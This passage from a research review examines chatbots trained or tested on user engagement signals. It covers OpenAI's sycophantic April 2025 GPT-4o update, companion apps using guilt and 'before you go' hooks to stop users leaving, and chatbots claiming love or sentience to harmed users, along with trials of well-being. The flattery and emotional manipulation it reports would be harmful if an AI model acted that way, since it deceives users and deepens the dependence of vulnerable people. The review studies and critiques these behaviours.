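But Irvine and colleagues describe Chai's bots as friends and mentors as well as fictional characters, and Nie and colleagues list social connection and well-being among the purposes of Meta's. A user might need a good mentor less over time. For these uses, a return visit could mean that the bot helped or that the user has come to depend on it.

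Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* that retention matters even in mental-health care, because a chatbot can't help people who leave. They included predicted retention in the reward for Slingshot AI's support chatbot, Ash, along with 25 other predictions about what the user would do next, such as gaining an insight, thanking the bot or complaining. In a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each group, the new version raised retention after seven days by 2.6 percentage points. Users also showed more insight and positive emotion in their messages, and agreed with the bot more often.

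### What a week or a month can miss

Meta's tests covered seven days and Chai's at most 30. People may use a new version more at first because it is new. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a paper on online experiments, warns that even distracting or confusing changes can initially raise engagement. A bot that flatters or provokes might also raise engagement until users tire of it.

Other effects build up slowly. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from technology companies, reports that a change to how a social network ranks posts can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily use. If changes to chatbots followed the same pattern and approached their full effect exponentially, a seven-day test would capture about 15 percent of it. Chai's results are consistent with slow growth, since the retention advantage of all three rewards was still increasing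 on day 30.

A short test can also favor the wrong version. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer checks on quality, and after a month those users were more active by most measures. The report on this test also cites an earlier finding that signals of quality can lower predicted engagement but raise long-term retention. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) proposes using early behavior to predict later effects, but doing this for a chatbot would require knowing which early reactions predict lasting use.

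Repeated short tests don't show whether gains last. If the changes in breadth from all eight of Meta's versions had lasted, they would have compounded to a gain of about 21 percent. Some of the gains may have faded within weeks, and the team says the models weren't entirely responsible for the overall growth in engagement. Keeping a small group on version 8 until the end would have shown how much of the improvement remained.

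Averages also don't show what happens to a few people. Senator Padilla's office (2025) published a letter asking Chai's chief executive how the company protected young users, after reports of self-harm linked to companion apps. A test with 10,000 users in each group is too small to detect rare harm. Even if it found no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 people in a million.

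Chai's length metric is especially unsuited to finding such cases because it leaves out conversations of more than 100 messages. In Moore and colleagues' study of people who reported psychological harm, some had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. The chatbot attributing great significance to the user was among the features most strongly associated with longer conversations. A company that had no such limit and looked only at average length would count such a conversation as a success.

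Finally, some versions are too risky to test on the public. Before the live test, Zhu and colleagues tried ten combinations of rewards on simulated users. Rewarding only the user's agreement achieved 95 percent of the full combination's gain in predicted retention, but the simulated users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. Rewarding long messages led them to dwell on their distress. The researchers didn't release either version because they feared harming vulnerable users. That was the right decision, but the evidence that agreement alone can keep people coming back therefore still comes from simulations.

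## Flattery and engagement-seeking in commercial chatbots

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then explained what it had changed in training. Companies rarely do this, so with most commercial chatbots, outsiders can record what the bot says but don't know what its developers rewarded.

### The GPT-4o update

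According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday, April 25. The new version praised users, encouraged impulsive decisions, and made angry people angrier. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

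OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model handled memory and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that the votes probably added to the problem because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

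An invented example shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.4 on votes, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.7. If votes make up 30 percent of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.82 to 0.77. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The order switches at 40 percent, so a small change near that point can reverse which answer training favors.

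OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times report *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They write that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. These accounts agree, but they all come from people inside the company.

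Votes are also unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which employees called GG and which came out before the company added the new reward. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. However, OpenAI's first post suggests that the company was already using votes in some way before it added the new reward.

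### Votes in training, return visits in testing

A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, so the incident doesn't directly show what happens when a company trains on mood, laughter or conversation length. Implicit reactions mattered later, when OpenAI chose which version to release.

Engineers made many versions of the update, picked the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested those on live users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one version, called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. HH became the April update.

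This is the best available sign that a more flattering commercial chatbot can have higher retention. But the report doesn't give the size of the gain, the number of users or the length of the test. Like Meta's tests of its AI characters, this one also compared whole versions that differed in many ways. OpenAI had been trying to improve the model's science, coding and memory too, and people may have returned because of those changes.

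Choosing among a few finished versions also shapes a bot's behavior much less than rewarding every reply, because the test can only select from what training has already produced. Still, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and repeated choices of this kind could gradually favor the same behavior.

OpenAI's other tests missed the flattery for different reasons. The model generally did well on automated tests of behavior, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Only the experts who chatted with the model had doubts. OpenAI says some of them found it "slightly" off, but that the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a different account, saying the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel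 to discuss sycophancy. A member of that team said HH was too eager to keep the conversation going.

OpenAI released HH because the users who tried it had liked it, and later said the release was the wrong decision. The live test may have accurately measured what those users liked, since the complaints after the release came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who may not be typical. A larger test using the same metrics might also have favored HH.

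OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behavior problems block a release even when user metrics look good, and to give more weight to testers' judgment. It also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, which should help prevent flattery that people tire of. But if OpenAI measures satisfaction by whether people return, it could favor another version like HH.

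GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It was less flattering, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT announced to employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the announcement linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI told them that it watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. In February 2026, when OpenAI was about to retire GPT-4o, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1 percent of users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day, and that some were protesting.

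In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would spend more time with it (People's Daily Online, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI said it had built in protections for children (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

### Goodbyes on companion apps

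Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* examines how six of these apps responded when a user tried to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the bot and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the apps' answers by hand. The abstract calls these exchanges "real farewells," although the user's side was simulated.

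| App | Manipulative answers to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4 percent. The researchers had expected Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, to behave differently.

They then tested whether such answers keep people talking. In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 bot named Jessie and then had to say goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral answer or one of five manipulative ones taken from the apps, chosen at random. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100.

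| Answer to the goodbye | Share of manipulative answers in the apps | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Leaving will hurt the bot | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
| The user owes the bot an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| The user will miss something | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
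| The bot won't let the user go | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| The bot ignores the goodbye | 3% | – | – | – |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral answer. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing," which led people to send nearly 16 times as many messages, or about three more, and stay 82 seconds longer. Because people were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the answer caused them to stay, although they were paid participants talking to an unfamiliar bot once.

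Curiosity helped explain why the hint kept people talking, while enjoyment explained none of the effect. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, people said again that they were leaving in 75 percent, and in 43 percent they replied politely, apparently to avoid being rude. When the bot pretended to grab one person by the arm, the person asked whether it was threatening them.

A company that tracked retention as well as conversation length would have a reason to remove the most aggressive tactics, because people said those would make them quit. It would have less reason to remove the hint, which kept people longest without raising their intention to quit. This inference is tentative, since what people say about an imaginary app may not match what they do with a real one. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked about equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and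 after 15.

The ranking of the apps is weak evidence of how their developers trained them. Chai's published research describes training on whether users keep talking, which would favor an answer that pressures the user to stay over a polite goodbye. Yet of the five apps that gave manipulative answers, Chai gave them least often. This doesn't show that such training is harmless, because outsiders don't know which rewards Chai was using by 2025 or what the other companies rewarded. Flourish's result shows that a companion app can let people leave, but Flourish may also have had a different model and different instructions.

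The researchers write that some platforms "actively exploit" goodbyes, but acknowledge that they don't know whether the behavior comes from optimization, developers' prompts or fine-tuning.

### Love and length in the logs of harmed users

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. These cases can't establish how common such crises are or how many would have happened anyway, but chat logs can at least show what the bot said.

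Moore and colleagues analyzed the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. On average, 65 percent of the chatbots' messages praised or encouraged the user. To measure how different kinds of messages were related to conversation length, the researchers fitted a separate equation for each kind:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁*x* + β₂*f* + ε.

Here *x* is 1 if a message is of that kind and 0 if not, *f* is the fraction of the conversation already completed, and ε is the error term. Because the outcome is a logarithm, *e*^β₁ is the ratio of how many messages typically follow a message of that kind to how many follow other messages at the same relative point. If β₁ were 0.7, the ratio would be about 2. It was more than 2 for expressions of romantic interest. For the chatbot's claims of sentience it was more than 1.5, if the paper's "more than 50% as long" means more than 50 percent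 longer.

The equation doesn't show that romance prolongs conversations. In a conversation of *N* messages, the number remaining is *N*(1 − *f*), so

log(messages remaining) = log *N* + log(1 − *f*).

Comparing messages at the same *f* therefore means comparing the total lengths of their conversations. For example, one conversation might have 20 messages and another 400, with romance beginning only after the hundredth message of the longer one. At the halfway point, 10 messages remain in the first and 200 in the second. The regression would link romance to the longer conversation even if romance had no effect on how long the person stayed. A better test would compare, among conversations that reached their hundredth message, those that then turned romantic with those that didn't.

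The equation also doesn't adjust for differences between people, and two of the 19 supplied 48 percent of the messages. Moore and colleagues widened their margins of error to allow for many messages coming from the same person, but this doesn't remove the bias from these differences.

Different behaviors also tended to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

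The sample was highly selected, and the study had no comparison group of ordinary users. Participants came forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, many came through a support group, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. A language model labeled the messages, and the quality of its labels varied. In small checks, it agreed closely with human judges about the chatbots' romantic messages and claims of sentience. But people confirmed only 4 of 13 messages it had labeled as attributing great significance to the user or the user's ideas, so the link between that behavior and conversation length is less reliable.

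These problems wouldn't stop a reward model from learning the same correlation. For example, a log might contain 20 conversations of 20 replies each and one of 400 replies, where every reply after the hundredth is romantic. Under Chai's rule with *K* = 2, 99.3 percent of the romantic replies count as good, compared with 92 percent of the others. A reward model trained on this log could learn to score romantic replies higher.

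A randomized test could expose a mistaken belief that romance lengthens conversations. If romance did lengthen them, the results would support keeping the reward, even if some users came to believe that the chatbot loved them.

### Inferring a reward from behavior

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, tried to infer what drives chatbots' replies to vulnerable users. They analyzed about 47,000 conversation turns. Users of Replika and Character.AI had donated some of the transcripts, and the rest came from a study in which 110 people chatted with GPT-4.1 over four weeks. A language model sorted the users' messages into five categories, such as inner distress and requests for help, and the bots' replies into seven, such as advice, follow-up questions and agreement.

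The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make the observed answers likely. When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to give practical advice, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, perhaps because the transcripts mixed more than a hundred different characters. Some of these differences may exist because the conversations were collected in two different ways.

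Over the four weeks, the chance that GPT-4.1 would respond to inner distress with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. It increasingly set limits or referred people to outside help, but it seldom challenged what they said. One would not expect these changes from a bot that had learned to prolong conversations. They need not reflect new training, because the bot remembered earlier sessions and so had different information each week.

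Chu and colleagues also compared groups of users, though they call most of these results exploratory. People with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness got fewer follow-up questions from GPT-4.1 when their distress had an external cause. On Replika, people with high scores got more questions when they expressed inner distress.

Chu and colleagues treat follow-up questions as good support because they can help someone think through a problem. The MIT group's question reward would also favor these questions, even if they only kept the conversation going. Counting Replika's questions therefore doesn't show whether they help users.

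The method also can't recover a company's training objective, as the researchers acknowledge. If a developer instructed a bot to ask a question whenever someone was sad, inverse reinforcement learning would infer a high reward for questions, even though no reward had taught the bot to ask them. On new conversations, the inferred policies predicted answers about as well overall as a simple count of how often each kind of answer followed each kind of message. They did better in rare situations, but they still only describe the bots' behavior.

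### Tracing behavior to its cause

Chatbots can learn to flatter from paid raters' preferences as well as from users' reactions. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models trained on preference ratings often gave a higher score to agreeing with a user's mistake than to correcting it. A commercial assistant could therefore become sycophantic without any training on thumbs-up votes, laughter or long conversations.

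Instructions that give a bot a personality can also explain much of what companion chatbots say. A character described as a jealous lover may object to a goodbye because that fits the description. In one log that Moore and colleagues studied, a user writing a screenplay had the chatbot play a character, then fell in love with the chatbot after it wrote love letters.

The researchers who studied goodbyes chose from the popular characters shown on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. If clinging characters hold people's attention, they may become popular and appear more often. An app could then select for clinging even if nobody had trained its language model to cling.

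A model trained on human writing could also learn both responses by imitation, without any reward for keeping people in a chat. People say "You're leaving already?" to their friends, and the bot that described grabbing the user by the arm put the action between asterisks, as people do in online role-play.

These causes can work together. A chatbot may learn clinging replies by imitation, its character's description may make them common, and a reward for continued conversation may make them more common still. Han and colleagues could link their assistant's extra goodbyes to the heart reward because they kept its other rewards the same. Williams and colleagues could control which replies their simulated users rewarded.

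Outsiders can test part of this by giving an open-weight model a companion app's instructions, without any training on engagement, and counting how often it tries to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. If it did so as often as the commercial app, there would be less reason to blame the app's training. Only the developer can run the more direct test on a closed system. For GPT-4o, OpenAI would have to retrain the April version without the new reward based on user votes and compare how often the two versions flatter people. Neither of its posts reports such a comparison.

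## Whether longer use leaves users better off

Training on users' reactions makes sense only if the changes that make a bot more pleasant, or keep people talking, also leave those people better off. Chai's and Meta's live tests measured retention and conversation length but not well-being. Comparing heavy users with light users can't show whether a chatbot helps or harms them. Someone whose partner leaves during a study may become lonelier and also talk to a chatbot more, so the chatbot would look harmful even if it helped. The best evidence comes from trials that randomly assign people to different bots and measure both their reactions to the bot and their well-being.

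### Assigned voices and chosen minutes

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice, and to have conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any subject the person liked. People chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages from 1 minute to almost 28.

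People who talked to the chatbot longer were lonelier at the end of the month, spent less time with other people, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and used it more compulsively. These results control for people's starting scores, but not for anything that happened to them during the month.

The March 2025 version of the paper also reported that both voices left people less lonely and less dependent than text did. That analysis adjusted for daily minutes, which the voices had increased, so the groups it compared no longer differed only by chance. Fang and colleagues' revised abstract still reports the link with voluntary use, but no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

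The assigned conditions still provide a useful test of engagement. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, 42 percent longer than people with text, and the researchers detected neither a benefit nor a harm. But the difference was less than two minutes a day, so the trial is weak evidence about an app that keeps people talking for hours. The study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the slight fall in loneliness over the four weeks could have been due to holidays or the season.

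### Warm bots over a month

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the bot's behavior much more directly. They found a pattern in a Llama model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding this pattern made the bot joke, claim feelings and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the bot formal and distant. The researchers built five versions, from coldest to warmest, and assigned 2,028 British adults to each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

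The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. The first five rows use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the bot was | +7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 | 3.42 to 7.46 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.53 | 1.37 to 3.69 |
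| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

The interval for emotional health is narrow enough that an average benefit or harm larger than a twentieth of a standard deviation is unlikely. A reward based on mood or ratings would therefore have favored the warm bots for a quality that did not measurably benefit their users.

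A reward based on users' reactions would have favored the warm bots most at the start. In the first session people rated the warm bots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points, because people were tiring of the warm bots and getting used to the cold ones. People also became sadder each week about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the warm bots. Much of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may have been the ordinary feeling of finishing something.

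Kirk and colleagues found that 45 percent of people came to like the bot more and became sadder to leave it. Another 23 percent came to like it less but still became sadder to leave it, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm bot instead of a cold one would add one person to this second group. The evidence for that estimate is modest (a one-sided *p* of 0.025), and the pattern is not a diagnosis of addiction.

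At the end of the study, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the bot, and 44 percent did. They had reported much more sadness about conversations ending than those who left without saying goodbye (65.6 against 35.9). A sentiment classifier would probably score a warm farewell as satisfaction, but here it was also a sign of attachment.

People found the moderately warm version most appealing, and they also became most attached to it. The warmest version put some people off, so a developer who tuned a bot for appeal would stop short of that extreme but still end up close to the setting that made people most attached.

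Ratings of helpfulness tracked well-being better than ratings of liking did. The researchers had also assigned people to discuss either their own lives or British politics. Those who discussed their own lives liked the bot slightly more (by 2.1 points) but found it less helpful (by 4.3), and their emotional health was slightly worse after a month (by 0.06 standard deviations). Warm and cold bots did not differ in helpfulness or in users' emotional health. Two comparisons don't establish a rule, but they suggest that developers would learn more by asking users whether a conversation helped than by measuring whether they enjoyed it.

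Measuring users' mood right after a conversation can also make its effect look worse than it turns out to be. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with health, work or relationships, or about their hobbies as a control. Right afterward, people who had discussed a problem felt worse than the control group. Two to three weeks later the groups didn't differ, although about three-quarters of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the bot's advice. Rewarding the bot for users' mood right after the chat would have taught it to steer people away from their problems, for a gain that disappeared within weeks.

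### Flattery after a quarrel

Some pleasant replies may do harm. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared replies that took the user's side in a personal conflict with replies that didn't, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

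The table shows how many points higher or lower people scored after flattering replies, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

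In every experiment, the replies people preferred also made them less willing to repair the relationship. When people wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 50 percent apologized or admitted fault after a flattering reply, compared with 75 percent after a critical one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI instead of a person lowered their trust in it but didn't weaken its effect on their judgment.

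The experiment with real conflicts is the closest to ordinary use but the hardest to interpret. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report telling one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The second version disapproved regardless of what the user had done. Nobody had established who was at fault, and some users may have had nothing to apologize for.

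None of the experiments had a neutral group, so part of the difference may come from critical replies pushing people to apologize. Cheng and colleagues say people often took neutral replies as approval. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm, because outside readers had agreed that an apology was due. All three experiments measured intentions soon after one reply or chat, and none followed people to see whether they reconciled or came back to the bot.

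### A year with companion apps

Trials lasting a month can't show what happens to people who use a companion chatbot for years. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The surveys measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

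The researchers propose a chain of effects. People who were heavily involved with chatbots at the start tended to remain so. Those who were more involved a year later spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. For intensity of use, the standardized coefficients for the last two links were −0.17 and about 0.14. Multiplying them gives the size of this path:

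−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

A person one standard deviation above average in intensity would have well-being about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower by this route, a very small but statistically significant difference.

Only the first link runs from one survey to the next. Zhang and colleagues asked about time spent with people only in the second survey, when they also measured later chatbot use and well-being, so the data can't show which changed first. The coefficients would look the same if people lost touch with friends during the year, became unhappy and then turned to a chatbot. Adjusting for well-being at the start accounts for people who were already unhappy, but not for those whose lives got worse later. Once the researchers accounted for use at follow-up, earlier use was not significantly associated with later well-being.

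Almost two-thirds of the original group also dropped out, and heavy users and happier people were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can recover the answers those people would have given. Two surveys can show that heavy use tends to last. Researchers would need to measure contact with people in at least three surveys, or experimentally vary how much people use chatbots, to test whether heavy use displaces friends.

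In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults four times in a year. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later felt more isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't significantly predict feeling less connected later. Loneliness evidently leads some people to chatbots, which explains at least part of the bad outcomes among heavy users.

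### Evidence that companions help

Chatbots can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, while watching YouTube or doing nothing didn't help. In a week-long experiment in the same paper, loneliness fell most on the first day and then stayed lower. Feeling heard explained more of the benefit than how well the bot performed. People also underestimated how much the chat would help, so they probably weren't just reporting the relief they expected.

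Over two weeks, the benefit looks smaller. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026, *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*) compared texting a chatbot every day with texting a stranger every day. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that the chatbot reduced loneliness by about 2 percent, the same as writing one sentence a day in a journal. Texting a stranger helped more, but the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the human pairs had first met briefly face to face. It is also unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

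Users' own accounts are more favorable than these measurements. According to the same review, they commonly report comfort, less loneliness and greater well-being. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) collected both kinds of evidence from 183 people, who were assigned to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health at any point.

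Among the Replika users, those who saw the bot as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had improved their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.71 by the last day). But they did not score higher on the separate scale of social health. They may have noticed real improvements that the scale did not detect, or a bot that seemed human may have made them feel that their social lives had improved. With fewer than 80 people completing the study in each group, the trial could also have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

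A chatbot built to improve well-being may do more. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, the app that never gave a manipulative answer in the study of goodbyes, in a six-week randomized trial with American students. Loneliness fell more among students who had the app than among those who didn't. Flourish also suggests coping strategies and sends weekly reports on mood, so the conversations may not explain the whole difference. The app gives badges and rewards streaks of use, which shows that a product can encourage people to come back and still help them.

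### When a good conversation is a good sign

If a user came for comfort or entertainment, their pleasure in the conversation is a fair sign that it made them feel better that day. For a lonely person on a bad evening, feeling heard is most of what the conversation can offer.

A user's reaction is a poor sign of whether a reply helped when the user needs sound judgment from the chatbot. After a quarrel, the reply that feels best may be the one that keeps two people apart, and a developer who rewards thanks or a cheerful answer will get more replies like it. The user's reaction also becomes less reliable over several weeks, as the appeal of a warm bot fades and attachment to it grows.

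None of these studies found that longer conversations did people more good, and the heaviest users were generally worse off. But loneliness and bad luck can lead people to use chatbots more, so long use isn't a measure of harm. For people with few friends, a long conversation could be welcome company or a substitute for making friends. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes the risk of a cycle in which isolated people turn to AI companions, see others less and become more isolated. Conversation logs can't show whether a chatbot is adding to someone's company or replacing it, but asking users every few months how much time they spend with other people might.

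Researchers have not yet trained two copies of a chatbot, one with a reward for users' mood or conversation length and one without, and tracked their users' well-being. Kirk and colleagues came closest, but they set the bot's warmth directly instead of training it on users' reactions. Such training could produce flattery, questions or some other behavior that no one has thought to test.
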